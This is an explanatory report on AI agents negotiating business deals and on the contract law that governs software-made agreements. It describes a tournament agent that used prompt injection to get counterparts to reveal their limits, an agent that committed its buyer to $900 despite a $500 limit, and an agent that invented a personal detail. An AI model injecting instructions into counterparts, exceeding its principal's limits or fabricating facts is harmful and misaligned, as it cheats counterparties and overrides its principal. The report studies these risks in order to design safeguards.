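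The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", relied on prompt injection, which means placing instructions to a model in text it should treat only as information. Its messages contained text disguised as an instruction from outside the negotiation, and some counterparts responded by revealing the terms they would accept. Whenever a counterpart then offered worse terms than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to manage that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. A human negotiator would probably recognise the disguised instruction as inappropriate, but a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the counterparty's messages as text and can confuse the two.

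The other agents rated Inject+Voss among the worst 4% of counterparts, which kept it from winning the tournament overall. Such ratings may do little to help a supplier that has lost money to an agent like this, since the buyer using it may never deal with that supplier again. The ratings came from AI agents, so they may not predict how a supplier's staff would react. *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that the agent's creator worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations.

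Before bargaining, "NegoMate", the overall winner, reasoned through its goals, the importance of each term, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it would walk away. Its instructions also included safeguards to keep this reasoning from its counterparts. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. Other agents' ratings placed it in the 97th percentile, so in this tournament an agent could keep its limits private and still be rated highly by its counterparts.

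The tournament took place in February 2025, and newer models may resist this kind of injection better. But the leakage rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that some risk remains even when a counterparty asks only ordinary questions.

### Better deals for stronger models

An agent can keep its limit secret and still bargain badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market the company ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

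Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but participants exchanged goods based on only one run. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The participants didn't know about this difference.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about an eighth of the mean price, $20.05. The gap was much larger for some items. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold it for $35. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and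 Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages may hide a real difference, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out. The participants' rankings of the runs are better evidence. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, whereas a company normally sees only the deal its agent made.

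The instructions given to an agent mattered less than the model it ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices or the chance of a sale. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the stronger model, so the size of the gap between models needs testing elsewhere.

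Some agents in Project Deal made mistakes unrelated to price. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, presumably because the short interview had not revealed that he had it. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed to have just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. In a business negotiation, an invented detail about stock or delivery capacity could mislead the other side into signing.

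### The book exchange

A second experiment, which Anthropic published in September 2026, had a similar outcome. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that 201 employees in six offices swapped books through their agents. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to try to get everyone a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

In the book swap described in Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than considerate ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12. If these results carried over to trade between companies, a buyer could ask its agent to treat suppliers considerately and still do almost as well, but would lose more by choosing a cheaper model. A book swap is a poor test of that, because no money is at stake.

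It's also unclear how closely the scores matched what people wanted. Clubic reports that Claude produced the rankings used for the scores, while NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* says the participants supplied ranked lists. If Claude inferred the rankings from what people told it, a participant could get a good score and still receive a disappointing book.

### Paying more, or too much

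A study of retail price negotiations found a smaller gap than Project Deal did. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. On the resin order, 2% would be 720 euros. Bargaining skill may have mattered more in Project Deal because second-hand goods have no standard price.

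The same study found that some agents ignored their principal's limits. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a price of $900 and committed the buyer to paying it. This would count as a success if only discounts were measured. Keeping the $500 secret wouldn't have helped, because the agent itself didn't treat it as a limit.

### Negotiation rules on top of A2A

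The A2A protocol governs how agents exchange messages, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, but neither specifies how agents should bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) added bargaining rules as message formats that fit inside A2A. An agent could make an offer, accept one, or reject it and leave, and every message had to include certain fields. In one version, a program checked each message before delivery and sent it back if it broke a rule.

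In the first test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each takes all of the good it prefers, the total is 400 points. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150 and the total is 300, or 75% of the maximum. To find the better division, at least one agent has to let the other know which good it prefers, so an agent that discloses nothing can get its own principal a worse deal.

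Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations for each of two Llama models under each set of rules.

| Model | Rules | Deals | Share of the maximum, when a deal was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27 of 30 | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message formats | 30 of 30 | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formats and checks | 30 of 30 | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 28 of 30 | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message formats | 30 of 30 | 83.5% |
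| Llama 4 Scout | Formats and checks | 30 of 30 | 82.8% |

The rules made less difference to the number of deals than the table suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed negotiations and found that two had ended in agreement. The software that read the results had missed them because the agents didn't write "ACCEPT" exactly as it expected. In the third, an agent made a counteroffer and accepted it in the same message. The smaller model therefore reached a deal in 29 of 30 negotiations, so the formats added one deal for this model and at most two for the other.

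Without rules, both models reached deals about as good as an even split. The formats helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but barely helped the smaller model. The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent.

The second test was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. If each bids its true value, the third agent wins and pays 65. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding less than 90. If it bid 75, it would still pay 65, and it would lose the item if a rival bid 80. If it bid 100 and a rival bid 95, it would pay 95 for an item worth 90 to it.

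The right agent won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. These errors did not affect the results because every bid was above 65. Against a rival closer to 90, some would have lost the agent the item or money. A company that only checked who won would have seen no difference between the models. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that switching the model behind an agent can change how it bargains even if the rules stay the same.

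Their evidence comes from only two fairly weak models, both running on the same hosting service. In a third test, three agents had to share out five tasks and reached agreement once in 24 attempts. The test couldn't show whether rules help, because a programming error gave the agents the same strict instructions in every condition.

### Sealed terms and fixed code

Companies could leave the final comparison to fixed code instead of letting agents bargain in free text. Each side would send its limits to a program that neither controls, and the program would report whether the limits overlap. For the resin, it would receive the buyer's maximum of 950 euros and the supplier's minimum of 850 and could set the price halfway, at 900. The program reads numbers in fixed fields and doesn't follow written instructions, so the kind of prompt injection that worked in Vaccaro's tournament would have no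 effect on it.

Sealing the limits doesn't fully protect them. A buyer who entered 950 and got a price of 900 can work out that the supplier entered 850. Splitting the difference also gives each side a reason to enter a false limit. If the buyer enters 910 instead, the price falls to 880, but the buyer would lose the deal if the supplier's minimum were 920. The program could use a price fixed in advance, such as last quarter's, and ask each side only whether it accepts. Neither side would then gain by lying, but they would miss every deal where that price was outside the range both would accept.

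The main drawback is that the code handles only terms stated in advance. If nobody stated the required temperature rating, it would accept a batch with the wrong one. It also can't find a trade that neither side entered, such as a lower price for a later delivery. A language model can raise such points in conversation, though the experiments with distributed facts show that it often doesn't.

The two approaches can be combined, with agents discussing the product and its conditions in ordinary language while code stores the price limit and blocks any commitment above it. This would have stopped the $900 phone purchase. If the agent can check only whether a proposed price is allowed, it also doesn't know the limit and so can't state it. A supplier could still discover the limit by starting at 1,000 euros and coming down in small steps until the agent accepts, so the buyer also needs a rule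 for when to refuse a price within the limit.

Software without a language model can also bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which update their estimates as new evidence arrives. In identical trading games, the Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, many of which the others rejected. The language models traded more conservatively but did about as well overall as the people. A supplier who wants repeat business might still prefer the language model.

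### Anthropic asks lawyers how agents should bargain

In October 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, reported that the company was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Anthropic reportedly wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a fair outcome. It declined to comment, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic calls the rules it is working on "negotiating norms".

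The norms would have to specify when an agent should consult its principal during a negotiation. An agent that asks about every concession saves little time, while one that never asks may buy a phone for $900. The norms would also have to specify how far an agent should distrust its counterpart. Too much trust makes prompt injection easier, but an agent that treats every question as an attack could refuse to disclose the operating temperature. Another idea is a signed document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

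Human representatives already work under such rules. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers, writing about the book exchange, noted that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test might have prevented the mistake with the duplicate snowboard.

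Certification wouldn't remove the advantage of a stronger model. Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that capable agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that the gap would widen if mainly the wealthy had access to the best agents. A small supplier could face the same problem when its cheap agent bargains with a large buyer's expensive one. Anthropic's norms for Claude also wouldn't bind a counterparty whose agent runs on another company's model.

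## Who is bound by an agent's message, and who is taken to know its contents

In the phone negotiation, an agent committed its principal to paying $900, although the principal had hoped to pay $500. The principal is probably bound. In the United States and many other countries, a company can't escape a contract merely because software agreed to it. The law is less clear on who pays when the software makes a mistake, and on whether a company "knows" a fact that its software received but no employee read.

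### Contracts that no person reviewed

Courts usually look at what two companies communicated, not what either privately intended, to decide whether they have a contract. Automated ordering still raised doubt about whether a contract existed, because when one computer places an order and another confirms it, nobody at either company intends that particular sale.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, removed this doubt in most American states. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 covers attribution, which links an act or message to the party responsible for it. If a company's computer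 automatically orders goods when stocks run low, the order is the company's own act.

The comments treat an "electronic agent" as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results, so the term is misleading. The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within set limits. But they also foresaw programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

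UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from how they behaved. Ordinary contract law still governs the contract's terms and most questions about mistakes.

In July 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws. The published text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) expressly cover "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models do. Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose.

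The person to whom an agent's output is attributed need not be the one who runs the software. The guide's factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a buyer negotiates through an agent run by a software vendor, all three would normally point to the buyer, who sets the limits and receives the discount. Attribution only establishes whose output it is, and other rules decide whether that person owes anything.

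### Where these rules apply

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA. New York is the exception, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, recognises contracts formed by electronic agents if the agents' actions are legally attributable to the party concerned.

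The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, as displayed in March 2026, still has the 1999 wording of the rule on contracts between electronic agents. The Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025) lists three acts, and its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists new projects, but neither list includes a revision of UETA. Individual states may still have changed their own versions.

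The UN model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's overview (2026), dated 1 September, tracks which countries have enacted its model laws but has no column for this one. That suggests little or no adoption so far, though the overview doesn't state this. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth adopted its own model law in September 2025, partly to help members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts.

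In August 2025, the European Union was still considering its options, including using the UN model law or issuing recommendations and voluntary contract terms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*). An external study was due in 2026.

### Output that nobody expected

Under the UN model law, a company can't disown an agent's action solely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, creates an exception. The other party can't rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

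- The company using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

Suppose the supplier's agent offers the resin at 9 euros a drum instead of 900. A buyer who knows the market should realise that the price is a mistake, so the buyer probably couldn't enforce the offer. The phone buyer would have a much weaker case for getting out of the purchase, because $900 for a $1,000 phone looks like an ordinary discount and the seller had no reason to suspect that the buyer's target was $500.

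A party that uses prompt injection to make another company's agent reveal or accept terms would also be in a weak position. It knows that the other company didn't expect its agent to follow those instructions, and UNCITRAL's guide lists third-party interference as a cause of unexpected output.

Article 8 fits dropped qualifiers less well. The test is what the user could reasonably have expected, regardless of what it actually expected. As evidence accumulates that language models omit conditions, a company will find it harder to argue that such an omission was unforeseeable. The other party may also be unable to detect the omission. A supplier that receives "we accept" can't tell whether the buyer read the whole offer or a summary that left out the temperature rating.

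### Typing errors and system errors

Section 10 of UETA has a narrower rule for changes and errors in messages between the parties. Suppose a person ordering resin from a supplier's agent types 400 drums instead of 40. That person can cancel the order if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, for example through a confirmation screen. To do so, they must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

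This right protects only individuals, so it doesn't apply if the buyer's own agent makes the same error. The comment calls an electronic agent's mistake a system error. The outcome then depends on the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure to detect errors.

If both companies agree to such a procedure, such as repeating every quantity back and comparing it, and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. Two companies could therefore give legal force to the kind of read-back that would have exposed the coffee mix-up. But section 10 concerns messages passing between the parties, so ordinary contract law applies when an email arrives intact and the buyer's own summariser drops the rating.

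### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

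In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on one of them. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

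Air Canada lost its case even though the correct policy was one click away. A supplier whose agent misstates a condition therefore shouldn't rely on a link to the full terms to protect it. But a court might expect more checking from a purchasing department about to spend €36,000 than from a grieving traveller.

The decision has limited weight. The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada also gave no account of how its chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance on what precautions would count as reasonable care. The case also concerned a false answer, whereas an omission raises the further question of whether the company had to mention the omitted fact.

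### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a dispute in which both sides had acted through software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program that had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it couldn't detect enough orders in the market. The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

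In April 2017, a fault at the exchange Quoine emptied much of its order book. Quoine's software then treated some customers' borrowing as insufficiently secured and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

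Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew of a mistake about a basic term of the contract. But B2C2's program had no knowledge in the ordinary sense, and its programmer was not watching the trades.

The majority asked whether, at any point from writing the program until the trades took place, the programmer knew that only a mistaken counterparty would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he didn't. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

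Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious. This test requires less foresight from the programmer and is closer to article 8 of the UN model law. But article 8 might not have helped Quoine, because parties can agree to depart from it and Quoine's terms made filled orders final.

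*Quoine* is hard to apply to language models. B2C2's program followed fixed rules and a person had chosen the price, whereas nobody writes each offer a language model makes. A court could look instead at the user's instructions to the model, but these may contain little about the disputed term. UNCITRAL considered a similar rule, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use would indicate its user's state of mind. It dropped the idea because contract laws differ too much, and left the matter to judges.

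### Receiving a message without reading it

Under section 15 of UETA, a company has received an email once the email enters a system that the company uses for such messages, in a form the system can process and the company can retrieve. This is true even if no one knows the email is there. The official comment to that section compares this to a mailed notice that the recipient never reads.

The manufacturer therefore received the whole resin offer, including the temperature rating, when the email reached its mailbox. Moving the email into a cluster or showing a summary in its place doesn't change that. An automatic acknowledgement proves that the email was received but does not, on its own, prove that its content matched what was sent.

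A sender that prevents the recipient from storing or printing a record can't enforce that record against the recipient. This could be a problem for systems like LAAC, in which the recipient asks questions instead of receiving a message. If the supplier wanted to rely on the permit condition, it would be safer sending a version the buyer could keep.

An organisation can receive a message without knowing what it says. In American sales law, section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code defines knowledge as actual knowledge, but a person can have notice of a fact without knowing it, for example by having reason to know it. The difference matters because an acceptance or a cancellation may take effect when it arrives, while fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

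Some rules depend on what a company should have known. Suppose the manufacturer warns in its reply that its production line will stop if the resin is late, at a cost of 20,000 euros a day, and the supplier's summariser leaves the warning out. Under the United Nations sales convention (CISG), damages cover losses that the party in breach foresaw or ought to have foreseen when the contract was made. The supplier would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the loss, because the warning was in its mailbox.

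### Whether a company knows what its software read

When a human employee handles a matter, the law often treats the company as knowing what the employee knows, which is called imputed knowledge. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, imputes a fact to the principal if the agent knows or has reason to know it and the fact is material to the agent's duties. Exceptions include cases where the agent is acting against the principal's interests. If a purchasing assistant reads about the 80 °C rating and forgets to tell the officer, the company still has notice of the rating.

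An AI agent doesn't fit this rule directly. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another and owes them duties. A program can't agree to this or owe anyone loyalty. The *Restatement* describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, much as the comments to UETA do. The buyer's summariser, which processed the resin email, is therefore legally closer to a filing system than to a human assistant.

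This could reward companies for replacing readers with software. A company whose human assistant read the email would have notice of the rating, while a competitor that used AI for the same job could claim ignorance. The competitor also chose the tool and, unlike the supplier, could have tested it. Under Article 10 of the UN model law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse a failure to comply with the law. These are good reasons to treat a company as knowing what its software processed.

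The case against extending the old rule to AI tools is that its assumptions don't hold for software. An employee has a duty to pass on important facts and usually understands which ones matter. A summariser may process "80 °C" without anything in its instructions or the email marking the number as important. Applied literally, the extended rule would treat a company as knowing every sentence in every attachment its system indexed. A seller could then hide a defect on page 140 of a specification and argue that the buyer's AI had read it. The company would also appear to know that the resin and the housing were incompatible as soon as one tool had access to both the mailbox and the engineering files, even if nobody had asked it to compare them.

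The Uniform Commercial Code already has a better test for organisations. A company has notice from the time a fact reaches the person handling the transaction, or from the time it would have reached them if the company had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably following them. A court can apply this test without deciding what a summariser "knows". It can ask whether relying on the summary was a reasonable routine for a €36,000 order, and whether the company had ever checked what its summaries left out.

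This test would also protect a careful company from an occasional failure. But nobody yet has reliable omission rates for business email, so a court would have little to compare a company's routine with.

### The 80 °C rating, lost in the buyer's summary

In the first version of the resin dispute, the supplier's email contains all four qualifiers. The buyer's summary omits the rating, and the officer accepts 40 drums at 900 euros for 6 July. The drums arrive with an 80 °C rating, as the email stated, and the manufacturer can't use them in a housing that runs at 90 °C.

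The CISG governs many sales between businesses in different countries, and UNCITRAL's overview lists Germany, France and the United States among its parties. Under the convention, a statement generally means what a reasonable recipient would understand by it, unless the recipient knew what the sender intended. A reasonable supplier would read the officer's email as acceptance of its offer. The contract is then for the 80 °C batch, with freight extra, and the drums match it.

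A company that accepts written terms is normally bound by the ones it didn't read, so the supplier doesn't need to prove that anyone at the buyer's company knew the rating. Under American law, the buyer could try to undo the contract for mistake, but it would usually have to show that the supplier caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The buyer might also bear the risk of the mistake because it chose to rely on a summary it knew was incomplete.

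The buyer's position improves if the supplier knew about the 90 °C housing, perhaps from an earlier order, because a seller can be responsible for supplying goods fit for a purpose the buyer has made known to it. But under the CISG a seller isn't liable for that kind of unsuitability if the buyer knew of it or could not have been unaware of it. The case could then depend on what a buyer using AI is taken to know. The supplier would argue that the buyer could not have been unaware of a fact in the email it was answering, and a court would probably agree.

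One AI error would help the buyer. Suppose the reply tool, working only from the summary, guesses the missing detail and confirms "40 drums of 95 °C resin". Under the CISG, a reply that changes the quality of the goods is normally a counter-offer, not an acceptance. If the supplier's summariser shortens this reply to "Buyer accepts" and the supplier ships the resin it originally offered, it may have accepted the buyer's version by its conduct, and would then owe 95 °C resin that it hasn't delivered.

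### Half-truths and silence

In the second version, the supplier's drafting tool drops the rating, so the buyer never receives it. The supplier has said nothing false about the temperature. English and American law don't generally require one business to tell another everything that might affect a deal, but a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. In the English case *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), a seller of land described farms as let without mentioning that the tenants had given notice to leave, and the court treated this as a misrepresentation.

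The resin email could also contain a half-truth. "We are pleased to offer our usual resin" would be one, because this batch has a lower rating. "Suitable for most applications" might be another, if the reader would take it to include the resin's normal uses. An email that offers only "40 drums of resin" is harder to classify. If the buyer has always received the 95 °C grade under that name, the supplier has arguably implied that this batch is the same.

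The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) treats silence as equivalent to a statement in a few situations. One is when a party knows it must speak to keep an earlier statement from becoming a misrepresentation. Another is when it knows the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal, and staying silent would be a failure of good faith and fair dealing. French law goes further. Since 2016, article 1112-1 of the Civil Code has required a party to disclose information it knows is decisive for the other's consent, if the other is legitimately unaware of it or trusts that party to disclose it.

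These rules don't all use the same test of importance. The working definition of a material fact, one that would change what a reasonable recipient decides, is close to only one of their tests.

| Legal question | When a fact or change is important enough |
|---|---|
| Can the buyer undo the contract for a misrepresentation? (*Restatement (Second) of Contracts*) | It would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, or the speaker knows that it would probably lead this recipient to agree |
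| Is a reply a counter-offer? (CISG) | It changes terms such as the price, quality, quantity or delivery |
| Did the seller have to disclose a fact? (French Civil Code) | It is decisive for the other party's consent and directly linked to the contract or the parties |
| Was an agent's action unexpected? (guide to the UN model law) | The party would have refused the deal or agreed only on fundamentally different terms |

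For the 90 °C housing, the rating would probably count as material under every test. For a part that never gets hotter than 60 °C, a different rating in the buyer's reply could still make the reply a counter-offer, because the CISG presumes that a change in quality is material. But the buyer would struggle to show that the rating was decisive for its consent. An AI tool that classified facts only as "material" or "immaterial" would miss this difference.

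### The 80 °C rating, lost in the seller's draft

The buyer should probably claim first for breach of contract, not misrepresentation. If the product name, an attached data sheet or previous orders indicate the 95 °C grade, drums rated at 80 °C don't match what the supplier promised. Liability for that breach doesn't normally depend on fault, so it doesn't matter whether the sales manager or the drafting tool left out the rating. The manager's private notes don't become part of the contract, because the buyer never saw them.

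Suppose instead that the two companies have never traded before and "resin" doesn't imply any particular rating. The supplier may then have promised nothing about temperature. The goods must still be fit for their ordinary uses, but whether use at 90 °C is ordinary depends on the trade. The buyer now has a weaker claim because it never told the supplier about the housing.

The buyer can also claim misrepresentation if the draft contained a misleading half-truth. Under the *Restatement*, the buyer may be able to undo the contract if it justifiably relied on a material misrepresentation, even if the supplier was honest. In England, the buyer can also get damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 unless the supplier proves that it believed its statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. A manager who typed the correct rating into the notes and sent the draft without reading it might have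 believed that the email was complete. It is much more doubtful that the manager had reasonable grounds for that belief, especially if the tool had dropped details before.

Fraud is harder to prove, because the manager knew the rating but may not have known that the email omitted it. It is harder still if an agent sends the email without anyone seeing it, because then one person knows the fact but nobody consciously makes the statement. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining an innocent representative's statement with someone else's knowledge. By the same reasoning, a supplier wouldn't commit fraud merely because an engineer knew the rating and the software omitted it. The supplier could still be liable for breach of contract or carelessness.

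A company that finds the omission and keeps quiet loses this protection. If the manager rereads the sent email on 10 June, notices the missing rating and waits for the buyer to accept, the silence is deliberate. The manager could easily send a short correction before the buyer replies, although it might lose the sale.

### Terms that allocate the risk in advance

Companies can settle many of these points in a framework agreement, a contract that governs their later orders. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), offers draft clauses. They wrote it for a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

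The draft lets parties agree which automated systems each may use, either by listing them or by setting technical or functional requirements. A party that uses a system the agreement doesn't allow might be in breach, or might have to accept whatever that system does and compensate the other party for any resulting losses. Two companies worried about omissions could set a functional requirement that the system work from the original message and not from a summary.

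The parties can also define an "unexpected outcome" by reference to limits written into the contract, what the parties could reasonably expect, or limits the user has set in accordance with the contract. The first option suits the resin purchase best. If the contract allows agents to buy only resin rated at 95 °C or higher, both sides can see that an agent who accepts an 80 °C batch has gone outside the limit. Limits that only one side can see would be riskier, because a buyer who regretted a deal could point to a setting the supplier had never been able to check.

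Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner give four versions of what happens next. Suppose the agreement contains the 95 °C limit, the buyer's agent accepts the 80 °C batch on 12 June, and the buyer notices only when the drums arrive on 6 July.

| Version | Rule | Likely position of the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user isn't bound by an unexpected outcome | Not bound |
| B | The user can object promptly, and both parties then review the action | Bound unless the supplier agrees to release it |
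| C | The user isn't bound but must give prompt notice | Unclear, since the clause sets no penalty for late notice |
| D | The user isn't bound if it gives prompt notice | Bound, if notice after more than three weeks is too late |

Version A leaves the supplier exposed for weeks to a cancellation it can't predict. Version D gives the buyer a reason to check what its agents have agreed, and lets the supplier rely on the deal once the time for notice has passed. A fixed period, such as two working days, would avoid arguments about what "prompt" means.

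A cancellation period could also cover ordinary omissions, which may not count as unexpected outcomes. Either company could have one working day to withdraw from any deal that no person had reviewed. This would cause little trouble for resin due in three weeks but wouldn't work for a lorry that has to leave in an hour. It would help only if somebody compared the deal with the original messages during that day, since anyone who just reread the summary would probably miss the same condition.

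The agreement should state which text prevails when the email, the order form and an agent's summary differ. Giving priority to the full message would confirm the probable result when the buyer's summary omits the rating. But it could hurt the buyer when the seller's draft omits the rating, because the full message then lacks it too. Agreed definitions can supply it. If "resin" means the product in a named specification, including its 95 °C rating, the seller has to deliver the usual grade or state any exception in a specific field. The same clause could define the units, date formats and time zones that agents might otherwise interpret differently.

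A dispute clause can specify the applicable law and the court or arbitrators. For automated deals, the parties might also agree to keep the original messages, pause further orders under the disputed terms and let an independent expert decide whether an agent exceeded its limits. They should also decide whether agents can start a dispute on their own. The UN model law covers automated steps that begin a dispute process set out in the contract, so a badly configured agent could turn a late delivery into a formal claim.

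These terms don't make the AI vendor pay for an omission unless the vendor is a party to them. UNCITRAL's model law leaves a user's claims against its software provider to other law. The manufacturer would have to rely on its own contract with the vendor, and software contracts often limit liability to an amount linked to the fees paid. If an email tool costs a few hundred euros a year, the cap would cover very little of a €36,000 order. A software buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on losses from dropped conditions, or for a right to test the tool on its own messages before using it. A small company will usually have to accept the standard terms and bear most of the risk.

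## Proving which agent sent what, and on whose authority

Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer disagree about what the resin email contained. The supplier's log has a version with the 80 °C rating, and the manufacturer's mailbox has one without it. Each company controls its own records, so either could have altered them or lost part of them. Neither can inspect the other's agent to see what it wrote or received. An arbitrator would have no independent way to establish which version was sent.

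Even an agent's owner has an incomplete view of what it did. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that an agent that delegates work doesn't see everything its sub-agents have read, can't interpret their models' internal calculations, and often gets only an explanation written afterwards. A counterparty usually sees only the message.

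### Who can act at each level of shared governance

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment by how much governance the agents share. In the first, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The manufacturer can make its own summariser and ordering agent keep logs in the same format, and it can read all the logs and switch off an agent that misbehaves.

Under federated governance, several organisations' agents work in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. The manufacturer can't change the supplier's agent, but the rules could require both companies to sign their messages, keep logs for a fixed period and hand those logs over in a dispute. The marketplace could exclude a company that refused.

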